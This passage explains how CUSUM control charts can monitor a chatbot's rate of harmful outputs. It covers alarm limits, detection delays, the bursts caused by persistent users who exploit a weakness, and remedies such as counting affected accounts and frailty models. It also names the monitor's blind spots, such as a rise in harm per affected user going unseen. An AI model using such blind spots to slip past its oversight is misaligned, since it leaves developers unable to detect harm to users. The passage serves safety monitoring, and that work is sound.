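Grading mostly sensitive requests also means the chart can barely detect problems elsewhere. If the harm rate doubled for ordinary requests alone, the graded sample would contain about one extra harmful output a day. A separate chart for ordinary requests, with a limit of 4.5, would take about 12 days to detect the change.

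### One persistent user

Every harmful output adds about 0.69 to the chart, so seven in quick succession add about 4.85, which exceeds the alarm limit of 4.5. One user who finds a weakness and keeps using it can set off the alarm in an afternoon.

Gomon and colleagues saw something similar when they charted hip replacements at 97 Dutch hospitals. At one hospital, several implants failed within a short time. Each failure raised the chart by log 2 regardless of that implant's risk, so the chart quickly crossed its limit and then fell back to zero. The researchers thought the crossing might be a false alarm.

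If the chatbot's harmful outputs come in bursts of five, as in the earlier example, the average wait for a false alarm at a limit of 4.5 falls from 350 expected harmful outputs (12 days) to 18 (14 hours).

One remedy is to count affected accounts instead of outputs. The chatbot then has 5.9 expected events a day, and false alarms come every 59 days. Detecting a doubling takes about two days instead of nine hours, but the nine-hour figure was unrealistic because harmful outputs come in bursts. This chart would miss a rise in harmful answers per affected user if the number of affected users didn't grow, so the developer should also track harmful outputs per affected account.

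The other remedy is to keep counting outputs and set the limit with a simulation that preserves the bursts. The developer resamples whole accounts, each with all its requests and graded outcomes from a period when the reference model was in use. A few very active accounts can dominate the simulation, so it needs many weeks of data.

*Risk-adjusted CUSUM control charts for shared frailty survival models* (Begun, Kulinskaya and Macgregor, 2019) includes the dependence in the statistical model for hip replacements. A shared frailty is an unmeasured factor that raises or lowers the risk of every case in a group. For a chatbot, the group would be an account, and the frailty would stand for how hard that user tries to get harmful answers. Most accounts have no harmful outputs, so the developer would have little data to estimate how much frailty varies between accounts.
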